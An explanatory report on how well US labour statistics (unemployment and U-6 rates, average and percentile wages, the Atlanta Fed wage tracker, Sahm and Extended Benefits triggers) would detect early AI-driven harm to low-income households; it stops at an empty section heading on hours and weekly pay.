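# Which economic statistics would detect AI-driven harm to low-income households early

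## How AI could hurt low-income households, and what an early signal requires

Governments and the public follow the economy mainly through a few headline figures. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. Average earnings are the mean pay of people in work. Consumer price inflation is the rate at which the price of a typical basket of household purchases rises. Each figure describes the population as a whole, so poorer households can become worse off while none of the three changes much. When all three look normal, most observers assume that households are getting by.

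Artificial intelligence (AI) is one possible cause of such a decline. Software that drafts letters, answers customers and keeps records could replace some paid work or lower the wages for it, and households without savings would be least able to absorb the loss. It is an open question whether AI is harming poor households this way, and some economic models instead predict large gains for the least educated workers. The practical question is which statistics would reveal any harm early. The candidates include the monthly headline figures and less familiar measures such as income at each point of the distribution, household spending, surveys of hardship and records of benefit claims.

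### Low-income households and low-wage workers

Low-income households here are roughly the bottom fifth by income, adjusted for household size. People who live together share rent and heating, so each person needs less than someone living alone. One common method divides income by the square root of the number of members, which makes $40,000 for four people equivalent to $20,000 for one.

A low-wage worker has low hourly pay but may live in a household with a high income. A teenager on a shop till may live with two well-paid parents, while a care aide on a better wage may support three children alone. In *Do Minimum Wages Help Workers in Poor and Low-Income Families?*, Neumark and Wohl (2026) measured this mismatch among workers earning no more than 125% of the minimum wage, using a US Census Bureau survey that follows the same families over time. Teenagers made up 24.6% of these workers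 in families with incomes above three times the poverty line, compared with 11.5% in families below half the poverty line. When the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, simulated a $15 federal minimum wage in 2017, only 17.5% of the workers due a raise lived in families at or below the poverty line, and over half lived in families above twice the line.

Many poor families also contain no worker at all, and no wage statistic covers them.

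In *Understanding the Employment Patterns of Workers in Low- and Moderate-Income Households*, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco first identified lower-income households and then looked at the workers in them. They set the cutoff at 80% of the median income for the area and household size, which includes more households than the bottom fifth. In 2023, 48.9 million Americans, or 27.9% of all workers, lived in such households. Nearly 84% of these workers had no income except their earnings, so their households would have little other income to offset a cut in pay or hours.

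### Six routes to a poorer household

Job loss is the easiest to see of the ways AI could hurt low-income households. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the damage as depending on the fraction of lost wages that new work, benefits or other sources replace. In past waves of displacement that fraction stayed below one, and workers suffered large, lasting earnings losses. Neumark and Wohl found that 8.5% of employed people in families below half the poverty line had left employment within about three months, roughly three times the rate in families above twice the line. An AI effect would have to be distinguishable from the job exits that already occur.

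Layoff counts can stay at zero while jobs disappear, because employers can cut jobs by hiring fewer people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for 5.0 of the 12.2 human jobs lost. When AI cost the same as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points entirely through reduced hiring, with no dismissals. The sizes depend on the assumptions, above all on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Palagashvili told a US Senate committee in 2026 that the clearest evidence of concern was among young people entering highly exposed occupations. A young adult without a first job may stay in the family home, and the household then has another person to feed but no extra wage.

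Employers can also keep workers but cut their pay or hours. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) described research on pay in AI-exposed jobs and warned that lower-wage workers have the fewest resources to cope with the change. Neumark and Wohl found similar losses after minimum-wage rises, when low-wage workers who kept their jobs still lost earnings because their hours fell. A count of jobs would have missed those losses.

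AI could also hurt low-income workers by pushing office workers into competition for their jobs. An office worker who cannot find another office job may take one in a shop or a warehouse, and employers tend to prefer the better-qualified applicant. *Underemployment and the Trickle-Down of Unemployment* (Barnichon and Zylberberg, 2019) models this ranking of applicants, with some skilled workers escaping the competition for skilled jobs by taking less-skilled ones, at the expense of less-skilled workers. The Great Recession fits this pattern. *Upskilling*, a study of employers' skill demands, reports that from 2007 to 2012 the unemployment rate rose by 6.4 percentage points among Americans without a college degree and by 2.3 points among graduates, while the graduate share of middle-skill jobs climbed quickly. Its explanation is that graduates moved down and took those jobs, but there are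 other possible explanations, since recessions also hit construction and factory work hard.

Layoffs of office workers can also hurt low-income households, because laid-off workers spend less on services such as restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning. If a layoff removes $50,000 of pay and new work or benefits replace 60% of it, the worker has $20,000 less income to spend at other businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a reason why firms would not hold back, which is that where N firms share a market, each bears only 1/N of the loss in demand that its own layoffs cause. The service jobs that depend on this spending pay badly. Full-time workers in food preparation and serving had median weekly earnings of $660 in 2023, against $1,117 for all full-time workers, and Kneebone and Holmes found that 9% of lower-income workers were in such jobs.

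Prices are the last of the six routes and the only one that requires no change in anyone's work. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and if their demand raises household bills, pensioners and disabled people who don't work would pay more too. The evidence is thin. Fortune (2026) mentioned surging electricity bills alongside a nationwide backlash against data centres, but this does not show how much data centres add to a bill.

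Several models suggest the opposite. In scenarios that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026 as *What will our economic future look like?*, pay for knowledge workers stagnates or, in the extreme case, falls by more than 10% by 2030. Pay in other occupations rises because cheaper design and permitting lead to more building, which increases demand for builders. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* predicts that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) will rise in every occupation, with the smallest gains in administrative services and some of the largest for high-school dropouts. Axios noted that data-centre construction is already increasing demand for electricians.

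These predictions deserve some weight, but they cover only part of the problem. Anthropic's model leaves out slumps in overall demand, so it misses harm that comes through falling demand for local services. It also does not follow individual workers, so it cannot show a cleaner losing hours while electricians' pay rises. The gaps RFBerlin predicts would be wider if changing jobs is harder than its model assumes. A useful statistic must detect gains for low-income households as readily as losses.

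### Why offices may come first

Earlier machines mostly replaced manual tasks (Kellogg Insight, *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?*, 2026), whereas AI affects white-collar work. In an Ipsos survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative (*AI at Work*, 2026), 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

The most direct evidence on poorer households comes from the second San Francisco Fed brief, *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 21 November 2025). It combines the 2023 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, with O*NET, a federal database that rates how important each of 41 work activities is to each occupation. The brief sorts the activities into high, medium and low exposure, according to how likely generative AI is to aid or replace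 them. It then ranks occupations by the relative importance of the high-exposure activities and labels the top quarter "highly exposed".

By this measure 30.6 million workers were highly exposed, and 6.06 million of them, or 19.8%, lived in lower-income households. Lower-income households supply 27.9% of all workers, so they are under-represented among the highly exposed. The published counts imply that 12.4% of lower-income workers were highly exposed, compared with 17.4% of all workers and about 19% of workers in better-off households.

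Among exposed lower-income workers, half did office and administrative support, compared with a third of all exposed workers. Many of the lower-income group were secretaries, receptionists or office clerks, and some 62% were women. Their median income was $28,000, against $23,000 for all lower-income workers, so these are among the better-paid jobs in such households. Losing them would push families that are just getting by towards the bottom fifth. Because the bottom fifth always contains a fifth of people, the damage would lower the income at its upper edge rather than enlarge the group.

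Exposure in this sense does not predict job loss, because it counts tasks that AI aids the same as tasks that AI takes over. Kneebone and Holmes left out AI-driven robots and AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, so AI's true reach is probably wider. To learn about actual effects, they held roundtables and listening sessions with 57 employers, training bodies and community groups. Some employers had postponed planned hiring to see whether AI could cover the need, and some had already cut jobs.

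Exposed workers differ greatly in how well they could cope with losing their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used another exposure measure and scored each occupation on savings, age, transferable skills and the density of local jobs. Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and 86% women, were in occupations that scored in the bottom quarter. The scores rest on evidence from localised layoffs. If AI cut many related office jobs at once, there might be too few openings even for people with savings and good skills.

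Some of the harm would fall directly on clerical workers in poorer households, and the rest would arrive later, through more competition for lower-skilled jobs and lower spending by customers. How much later is hard to say. The American Economic Association's *Understanding "underemployment"* (2019) summarises Barnichon and Zylberberg's finding that the share of US graduates in lower-skilled jobs rose from 38.5% in 2008 to 41.5% in 2012, and that this share trails unemployment by five to eight quarters. That lag comes from recessions, and a gradual decline in office hiring might have a different one, but the pressure could plausibly take more than a year to reach shops and kitchens.

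### Four tests for a statistic

The following sections assess each measure by how late it arrives, how noisy it is, whom it misses, and whether it can help identify a cause.

An early signal requires a short detection delay, which is the time from the start of the harm until a published figure shows it clearly enough to act on. The publication lag, the time between the end of the period a statistic describes and its release, is only part of this delay. Suppose an annual income survey comes out nine months after the year ends, and incomes start to fall on 1 July. The first release to include the fall appears fifteen months later, and it averages six bad months with six normal ones. The first release to cover a full bad year appears twenty-seven months after the fall begins. Where a statistic triggers aid, as in proposals to tie aid to the jobless rate, households lose money and suffer hardship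 during the delay.

MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that GDP and unemployment show a disruption only after the adjustment has happened. It proposes an index of where AI's abilities overlap with workers' skills, which puts 11.7% of US wage value within AI's technical reach, compared with 2.2% where adoption is already visible. The index can give an early signal because it measures what could happen, but it cannot show that any household is worse off.

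Noise sets a floor under what a survey can detect. Suppose 14% of a sample of 5,000 people report a hardship such as missing meals, and a year later the agency asks a fresh sample of 5,000. Chance alone would make the two percentages differ. The typical size of that chance gap, its standard error, is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate and n the size of each sample. Here it comes to about 0.7 percentage points. By the usual 95% convention a change stands out only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 points, so a rise to 15% could be luck. In a subgroup of 500, say single parents in one region, the threshold is about 4.3 points, and the rate would have to go from 14% to more than 18%.

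A true rise of exactly 1.4 points would cross the threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed change as to enlarge it. The true rise must be about 2 points in the full sample, and more than 6 in the subgroup, to have a four-in-five chance of being detected. The formula assumes simple random sampling, but most household surveys cluster their interviews by area and reweight the answers. This usually raises the thresholds, though re-interviewing the same people can lower them.

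Studying poor households means using only a small part of a survey's sample. To analyze low-wage workers by family income in the Current Population Survey, the main US jobs survey, a researcher can use only people who answered both the wage questions and the annual income questions, which leaves a quarter of one month's records. Neumark and Wohl therefore used a survey that over-samples low-income areas.

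Watching many indicators at once also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Lowering each indicator's false-alarm rate to 0.5% brings the total back to about 5%, but raises the threshold in the 5,000-person survey from 1.4 points to 1.9. Another option is to wait until at least two of the ten signal harm, which happens by chance about 9% of the time. However, real indicators are not independent. A recession moves most of them together, and in that case several signaling harm at once is not evidence that AI is the cause.

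Coverage concerns which people a statistic leaves out. Kneebone and Holmes counted people with some earnings in the past year, so their 48.9 million excludes anyone out of work for longer. Payroll data miss the self-employed, and benefit records miss people who never claim. These gaps matter most when harm moves people into or out of the data. If a worker loses a job and drops out of a wage series, the average wage of those who remain can rise.

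Identifying the cause of harm is the hardest requirement for an early signal to meet. A Brookings review of research on AI and jobs found the measured effects inconclusive so far. According to the review, exposed occupations may also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily the work moves online, and how far they depend on immigrant labour or face tariffs. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern as AI. Statistics broken down by occupation, age or place at least allow a comparison between exposed and unexposed groups. A survey of missed meals measures hardship much more directly, but it doesn't show why a family's income fell.

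## The unemployment rate

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Each month, interviewers approach about 60,000 households, which contain some 110,000 people. They ask what each person did during one reference week, usually the week containing the 12th of the month, and a computer program classifies the answers. The interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed, as BLS explains in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*.

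A person who did any paid work at all in that week is employed. So is someone who was off sick or on holiday from a job, or who worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. A person is unemployed if they had no job, took an active step to find one in the previous four weeks, and could have started work. Sending an application is an active step, but reading job advertisements is not. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they are not searching. Everyone else aged 16 or over is outside the labour force, apart from people in institutions and the armed forces, whom the survey excludes. The rate is then

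unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

Someone who stops looking for work no longer counts in either the numerator or the denominator of the unemployment rate. Suppose 95 people in a town have jobs and 5 are looking, so the rate is 5%. If two of the five stop looking, the rate falls to 3 in 98, or 3.1%, although nobody has found work.

Shorter hours don't change the rate either. In a BLS example, a woman loses a full-time bookshop job on the Wednesday of the reference week and spends Thursday and Friday applying elsewhere. She counts as employed that week because she worked for three days. An office clerk who loses her job and takes a worse-paid one in a warehouse also counts as employed, and interviewers do not ask people with jobs whether they are looking for another.

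### A falling rate in November 2026

BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly jobs release, put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Over the same year, employment fell by 123,000 and the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million. The labour-force participation rate, the share of the adult population working or looking for work, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%.

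The fall in participation looks like hidden job loss. If participation had stayed at 62.5%, the labour force would have been 172.4 million. With the same 163.6 million people in work, 8.7 million would have been unemployed, a rate of about 5.1%. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) wrote that the rate had fallen for "the wrong reason" and cited the million people missing from the labour force.

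Most of that million comes from a change in the survey's weights. The survey covers only a sample, so statisticians weight the answers to match the Census Bureau's estimates of the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They update those estimates every January without revising the figures for earlier months. BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) reports that the new estimates included fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over. Applying them to December 2025 lowered the labour force by 1.417 million and employment by 1.432 million, but left the unemployment rate at 4.1%.

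The table applies the same proportional correction to November 2025, so that both ends of the year are on roughly the same basis.

| | Nov 2025, as published | Nov 2025, new weights (approx.) | Nov 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employed (millions) | 163.8 | 162.3 | 163.6 |
| Labour force (millions) | 171.5 | 170.1 | 170.5 |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| Employed share of adults | 59.6% | 59.2% | 59.3% |
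| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

On this basis employment rose by about 1.3 million. The separate survey of employers also showed growth, averaging 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October. Holding participation at 62.0% gives an unemployment rate of about 4.3%, so the rate would still have fallen. The result is sensitive to rounding, because a tenth of a point of participation is about 276,000 people. Subtracting the published 0.4-point effect from the published participation rate of 62.5% gives 62.1%, and an unemployment rate of about 4.5%.

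BLS uses a similar correction in its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* and warns that it cannot determine when the population's make-up changed, so the middle column is only an approximation.

Ageing and immigration could account for the rest of the fall in participation. Baby boomers are retiring, and Wolfers (2026, *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*) adds that deportations and lower arrivals have removed people who would have worked. The economy therefore needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Estimates of this break-even job growth range from 77,000 a month at the Kansas City Fed to slightly below zero at the Dallas Fed. The Dallas Fed's estimate was about 250,000 a month in 2023 (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Welcome to the new zero’*).

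The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how many people have arrived or left. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) puts net migration in 2025 at between −10,000 and −295,000, while *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* (Kolko) cites a Congressional Budget Office figure of +408,000.

Some people may still have left the labour force because AI reduced hiring in their line of work. The November figures neither show this nor rule it out, since they do not separate occupations exposed to AI from others or record whether AI was the reason a person stopped looking for work.

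### Small groups and missing answers

The monthly release does not break unemployment down by household income. The closest proxy it includes is the rate for people aged 25 and over without a high-school diploma, which was 4.3% in September 2026, 5.8% in October and 5.0% in November. Read one month at a time, these figures suggest a sudden crisis and then a partial recovery.

BLS's *Statistical summary table* for November 2025 lists the smallest change that is statistically significant at the 90% level, a looser standard than 95%. For adults without a diploma it was about 1.5 points, compared with 0.26 points for the national rate. The October jump in this group's rate was right at the 1.5-point threshold, and more than half of it had reversed a month later. With a rate near 5%, unemployment in this group would have to rise by almost a third for a single month's change to be significant.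 Averaging three months gives a steadier 5.0%, but it delays the signal. It also removes less noise than averaging three independent samples would, because three-quarters of the households are the same from one month to the next.

Even the national rate's monthly changes are mostly within the margin of error, as the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* shows for January 2022 to January 2026.

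The noise is growing because fewer households answer the survey. The response rate was 90% in 2013 and fell below 70% in 2024, according to *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an Atlanta Fed analysis. It cites an estimate that two months of data are now needed to match the precision of one month when the response rate was above 90%. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BLS had relaxed its precision standard for the survey in April 2025. The smallest change in the national rate that the survey must be able to detect as statistically significant rose from 0.2 points to 0.3.

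The series has no data for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the interviews, and BLS never filled the gap. The response rate in November 2025 was 64.0%, the lowest on record, according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. The overall rate had returned to its earlier downward trend by February 2026, but Miller and Pitts found that this was because households recruited before the shutdown were answering unusually often. Response rates among households recruited afterwards were mostly below trend. The older group will have left the sample by January 2027, so the overall rate could drop again.

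Missing answers could also bias the rate. Miller and Pitts cite research in which people who reported being unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to miss later interviews, which would lower the measured rate. GAO found that studies of the national rate detected only limited bias, but none of those studies covered the years after 2021. Even if the overall bias is small, the bias for poor households could be large, and the national studies would not show it.

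BLS publishes the unemployment rate about three weeks after the reference week, and all 14 experts GAO interviewed considered that quick enough for policy and business decisions. But one pointed out that the report did not fully capture the business closures of March 2020 until its May release.

### Broader measures

BLS also publishes measures that include some of the people the unemployment rate leaves out. The best known is U-6, one of six in its *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization*:

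U-6 = (unemployed + marginally attached + part-time for economic reasons) ÷ (labour force + marginally attached)

Marginally attached people want a job, could take one, and have looked for one in the past year but not in the past four weeks. People working part-time for economic reasons would prefer full-time work but had their hours cut or could not find a full-time job.

In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, about 1.5 million were marginally attached to the labour force and 4.5 million were working part-time involuntarily. U-6, which counts all three groups, was therefore about 7.5%, down from 8.7% in the counts first published for November 2025. Involuntary part-time work fell by about a million over the year, or nearly a fifth. The January reweighting cannot explain that fall, because it changed total employment by less than 1%. If AI had been pushing large numbers of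 people out of the labour force or onto short hours, U-6 should have risen, but it fell by more than the headline rate did.

U-6 also has gaps. In November 2026, 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, but U-6 includes only the 1.5 million who were marginally attached. Adding the other 4 million would raise U-6 to about 9.6%. U-6 leaves out a parent who wants 25 hours a week but gets 12, because she does not want full-time work. It also leaves out a warehouse worker whose week shrinks from 48 hours to 36, because he still counts as full-time.

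The part-time count can also give a false alarm. It rose by 909,000 between September and November 2025, more than twice the change needed for statistical significance, and the increase had fully reversed a year later.

The employment-population ratio, the employed share of all adults, does not depend on who is looking for work. A person who loses a job lowers it whether they search for another, give up or retire. But an ageing population also lowers it, and new population weights can too. The published ratio fell from 59.6% to 59.3% over the year to November 2026, but on consistent weights it rose slightly. The ratio is also less sensitive than the number of unemployed. A twelve-month change must be about 0.4 points, or more than a million people, to be statistically significant, compared with about half a million for the number of unemployed. Limiting the ratio to people aged 25 to 54 removes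 most of the effect of retirement, but leaves out the youngest workers, who may be the first affected by a fall in hiring.

People out of work for 27 weeks or more made up 28% of the unemployed in November 2026, which Lichtenberg reports is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Their number was about 1.9 million, the same as a year before, and their share rose because there were fewer newly unemployed people. The higher share still suggests that people without work are finding it hard to get hired, even while few others are losing their jobs.

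None of these measures covers people who have moved to worse jobs. The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity (LISEP), a research group, tries to include some of them. LISEP's *Nearly One-in-Four Workers ‘Functionally Unemployed,’ Says Ludwig Institute* adds together people without jobs, people who want full-time work and cannot get it, and people earning less than $26,000 a year in 2025 dollars. The total was about 25% in November 2025. The measure would miss a clerk whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000, and it includes low-paid workers with well-paid spouses. It is useful for showing how common low pay is, but only changes in it could give an early warning, and LISEP described the figure as continuing to hover around the same level.

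### Rules that trigger on the rate

Governments and economists have turned the unemployment rate into automatic rules, mainly for recessions. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best known in 2019, as a trigger for sending payments to households. Let A(t) be the average unemployment rate over the three months ending in month t. The Sahm rule signals a recession when

A(t) − min[A(t−1), A(t−2), …, A(t−12)] ≥ 0.50 percentage points

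The rule triggers when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous year. Averaging reduces noise, and comparing the rate with its own recent low avoids the need to define a normal rate. If unemployment starts rising by 0.1 points a month, the rule triggers on the sixth month's data, which BLS publishes early in the seventh.

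The rule is much worse at detecting a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment rises by a steady r points a month, the difference between the current average and the lowest of the previous twelve settles at 12r, so it reaches 0.50 only if unemployment rises by at least half a point a year. An increase of 0.4 points a year could take the rate from 4% to 8% over ten years without triggering the rule. This is not a defect in a recession signal, but AI could plausibly reduce office hiring at about that pace.

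The rule can also produce false alarms. It triggered on the data for July 2024, but no recession followed. Part of the rise in unemployment that year came from people who had started looking for work without having lost a job.

A second set of rules decides when unemployed people can draw benefits for longer. Regular state benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the federal-state Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, adds 13 weeks when a state meets certain thresholds. Every state must use a test based on the insured unemployment rate, the number of people drawing regular benefits as a share of the jobs that the insurance covers:

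13-week average insured rate ≥ 5%, and ≥ 1.20 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years

States may also adopt a test based on the ordinary unemployment rate:

3-month average rate ≥ 6.5%, and ≥ 1.10 × the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years

If the unemployment rate reaches 8% and meets the same 1.10 condition, the extension is 20 weeks. Under a separate optional test, the programme opens at an insured unemployment rate of 6%, regardless of the rate in earlier years.

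These thresholds are high. If a state's unemployment rate rose from 4% to 6%, 50% more people would be out of work, but the state would not meet the second test. The look-back conditions can also end extended benefits while unemployment is still high. If a state's rate rose to 7% and stayed there, after two years it would no longer be 10% above its level in either earlier year, and the extension would end. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 recession and temporarily let states look back three years. The insured rate also falls when people exhaust their benefits, whether or not they have found work.

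### Anthropic's case for the rate

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) proposes using the unemployment rate as the primary trigger for policy on AI and jobs, on the grounds that the rate is widely understood, is regularly measured and directly reflects the health of the labour market. The framework sets out three tiers of disruption.

At about 5% unemployment, with workers changing jobs faster than they can adapt, Anthropic recommends investment accounts for every American, wage insurance for people who move to lower-paid jobs, and training grants. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance, pay for basic needs when benefits run out, and have government manage how fast firms displace workers. For a third tier, when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, it lists options, including a universal basic income and new taxes on AI use, without yet endorsing any. It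 also says that the triggers for Extended Benefits "can fire late and unevenly" and suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

Anthropic cautions in the framework that people may keep their jobs while their pay, security and quality of work get worse, which matters a great deal for poorer households. It therefore wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income as well as unemployment. However, the framework gives a threshold only for unemployment, so a government following it would have no number to act on for the other measures.

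The unemployment rate is a reasonable choice for deciding when to spend very large sums. The tiers are so far apart that sampling error hardly matters, and the rate barely moved in the January reweighting that disrupted the participation and employment figures. Politicians would also find it hard to dispute a figure that the public has followed for decades. Anthropic rightly proposes opening the first tier's accounts before disruption is visible, rather than waiting for 5%, because savings need time to grow.

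The second tier could leave poor households waiting too long. Since 1948, the monthly unemployment rate has reached 10% only in 1982–83, October 2009 and 2020. Starting from the November 2026 figures, reaching 10% would take about 10 million job losses if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work, or about 18 million if half of them stopped looking. People who moved into worse jobs would not count as unemployed.

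Kneebone and Holmes identified about 3 million lower-income workers in highly exposed office and administrative jobs. If all of them lost their jobs and kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.8%. That would be a disaster for those families, but the rate would still be more than four points below the second tier. A lower threshold would help, but ordinary recessions would also meet it, and the unemployment rate does not show whether AI caused the job losses.

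In November 2026 unemployment was at its lowest since January 2025, but average hourly pay had risen by 3.0% in a year while prices had risen by about 3.7%. This is an example of Anthropic's caveat, whatever the cause.

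## Average earnings and wages by percentile

The 3.0% pay rise in the year to November 2026 is the growth in average hourly earnings, which BLS calculates each month from employers' payrolls. BLS's *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey* describe a sample of about 122,000 businesses and government agencies that employ roughly a third of everyone on a nonfarm payroll. For private-sector jobs, BLS adds up the pay and divides it by the hours:

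average hourly earnings = total payroll ÷ total paid hours

Average hourly earnings were $38.10 in November 2026. Because the average is per hour, a job with 40 hours a week counts twice as much as one with 20. BLS's *Real Earnings* (2026), a monthly release that compares pay with prices, warns that the figure does not represent "typical" jobs or workers.

A large pay cut at the bottom barely moves average hourly earnings. Suppose the lowest-paid fifth of hours worked pay about $15 an hour, and employers cut that to $13.50. The average would fall by 30 cents, or 0.8%, and a 0.9% raise for everyone else would cancel out the drop. BLS publishes a second average, $32.86 in November, that leaves out most managers, but it still covers about four-fifths of private payroll jobs.

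### The composition effect

Average pay can also rise because low-paid people lose their jobs. If five people earn $15 an hour and five earn $45, all working the same hours, the average is $30 an hour. If two of the $15 workers then lose their jobs and nobody else's pay changes, the average rises to $33.75.

Before: (5 × 15 + 5 × 45) ÷ 10 = $30

After: (3 × 15 + 5 × 45) ÷ 8 = $33.75

Suppose two of ten workers lose their jobs. The average wage of the eight who are still employed is $33.75, up 12.5% from the original average of $30, although the ten people together earn 10% less. The 10th-percentile wage, the level that a tenth of workers fall below, is still $15. Counting the two jobless people at zero lowers the average to $27 ($270 ÷ 10). Economists call the false gain in the average wage a composition effect, because it comes from a change in who is counted, not in anyone's pay.

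Average hourly earnings rise when workers who earn less than the average lose their jobs, and most clerical workers earn less than the average. BLS's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) reports that full-time office and administrative workers had median pay of $1,011 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or about $25 an hour for a 40-hour week. If AI eliminated clerical jobs amounting to 1% of all paid hours, average hourly earnings would rise by about 13 cents.

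Over the year to that quarter, the number of full-time office and administrative workers fell by 3.2% and their median pay rose by 3.5%. Raises would increase the median, but so would losing the lowest-paid jobs. Some of the change could also be sampling noise.

The pandemic produced a much larger composition effect. Annual growth in real average hourly earnings reached a record 7.7% in April 2020 because employers had let millions of low-paid workers go that spring, according to Trading Economics' *United States Real Average Hourly Earnings YoY*. The effect reversed as those workers returned. YCharts' *US Real Average Hourly Earnings YoY* shows growth of 1.7% in March 2021 and a fall of 3.4% in April 2021, when the comparison month became April 2020. Calculated Risk (2025), an economics blog, describes the same spike and reversal in pay before inflation.

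Median pay was also a poor indicator of harm in 2020. Between the first and second quarters, the number of full-time wage and salary workers fell from 116.9 million to 104.3 million, and their median weekly pay rose from $951 to $1,008. If all 12.6 million had earned less than the median, and nobody else's pay had changed, the new median would have been about the 55th percentile of pay before the job losses. The published median did not return to $1,008 until the last quarter of 2021.

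### Wages by percentile

Wage percentiles can show losses at the bottom that high earners' raises hide in an average. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, the real 10th-percentile wage fell 16.2% between 1979 and 1985, while the median fell only 0.5% and the 90th percentile rose 3.2%. The 10th percentile did not reliably exceed its 1979 level until 2015.

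Percentiles also have the composition problem because they describe positions in the wage distribution, which different people may hold each year, as Poleg notes in *The Long Wage Compression*. The ten-worker example doesn't show this because several people earn exactly $15. In real data, wages are more spread out, so the 10th percentile rises when the lowest-paid workers drop out. The Economic Policy Institute's figures imply that in 2020 the real wage rose by 6.6% at both the 10th percentile and the median, and by almost 8% at the 90th.

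Some of the gain at the bottom was genuine. The median and the 90th percentile fell back in 2021, but the 10th percentile rose slightly. The institute also cites the economist Arindrajit Dube, who found that low-paid workers' gains after 2019 remained when adjusted for changes in workers' age, education and gender.

BLS publishes percentiles of weekly pay about three weeks after each quarter ends. The figures come from one-fourth of the monthly household sample, and the main table covers only people who usually work at least 35 hours a week. In the third quarter of 2025, it left out 24.1 million part-time employees, about one in six wage and salary workers. Their median pay was $387 a week, compared with $616 at the 10th percentile of full-time workers. The figures also exclude the self-employed, and therefore many gig workers.

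### Following the same people

The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) avoids false gains by comparing each person's hourly wage with their own wage 12 months earlier, both reported in the household survey. The Atlanta Fed publishes the median percentage change, usually by the second Friday of the following month.

In the ten-worker example, the tracker would show no growth instead of 12.5%, because it would compare wages only for the eight people who kept their jobs. It would miss the harm to the two who lost their jobs, since they have no second wage. It also leaves out school-leavers who cannot find a first job. Because the tracker covers only people employed at both interviews, it needs to be paired with a measure of job loss.

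In August 2026 the tracker was at 4.1%, while average hourly earnings had grown by 3.1% and prices by 3.4%. Wages grew by 5.0% for people who had changed jobs and 3.6% for those who had not. The tracker is often higher than growth in average earnings because people who stay in work gain experience and promotions, while average earnings are held down as well-paid older workers retire and low-paid young ones replace them. The tracker can therefore be above inflation even when pay for a given job is not keeping up with prices.

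The Atlanta Fed also publishes tracker results by position in the wage distribution. For *Lower-Wage Workers Lost Their Raise Lead*, Poleg independently made a similar calculation from the public survey records, dividing workers into quarters by the average of their two wages. Using the first wage alone would put people whose wage was temporarily low or underreported in the bottom quarter, and their return to normal would look like fast growth. With data to June 2026, Poleg found that lower-paid workers no longer got the biggest percentage raises.

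These results are slow to show a change because each figure is a change over 12 months, and Poleg then averages the figures over another 12 months to reduce noise. If low-paid workers had been getting raises of 4% a year, spread evenly through the year, and the raises stopped, the published figure would still be about 3.4% after six months and 1.8% after a year. It would take almost two years to reach zero.

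Poleg's wage measure for hourly workers also excludes overtime, commissions and tips. If office layoffs leave a restaurant half empty, a waiter could lose much of his tip income while his recorded wage stays the same. Top-coding, which caps the highest earnings in public records, can distort the gap between high and low earners by hiding raises at the top, but it has little effect on the figures for the lowest-paid quarter.

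The sample is also shrinking. The Atlanta Fed had 10% fewer people to compare in November and December 2025 than in September. Since there were no interviews in October 2025, people interviewed in October 2026 cannot be matched to an interview a year earlier. BLS could not produce reliable weekly pay figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 either, so the next full-quarter comparison with a year earlier will be for the first quarter of 2027.

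### Hours and weekly pay

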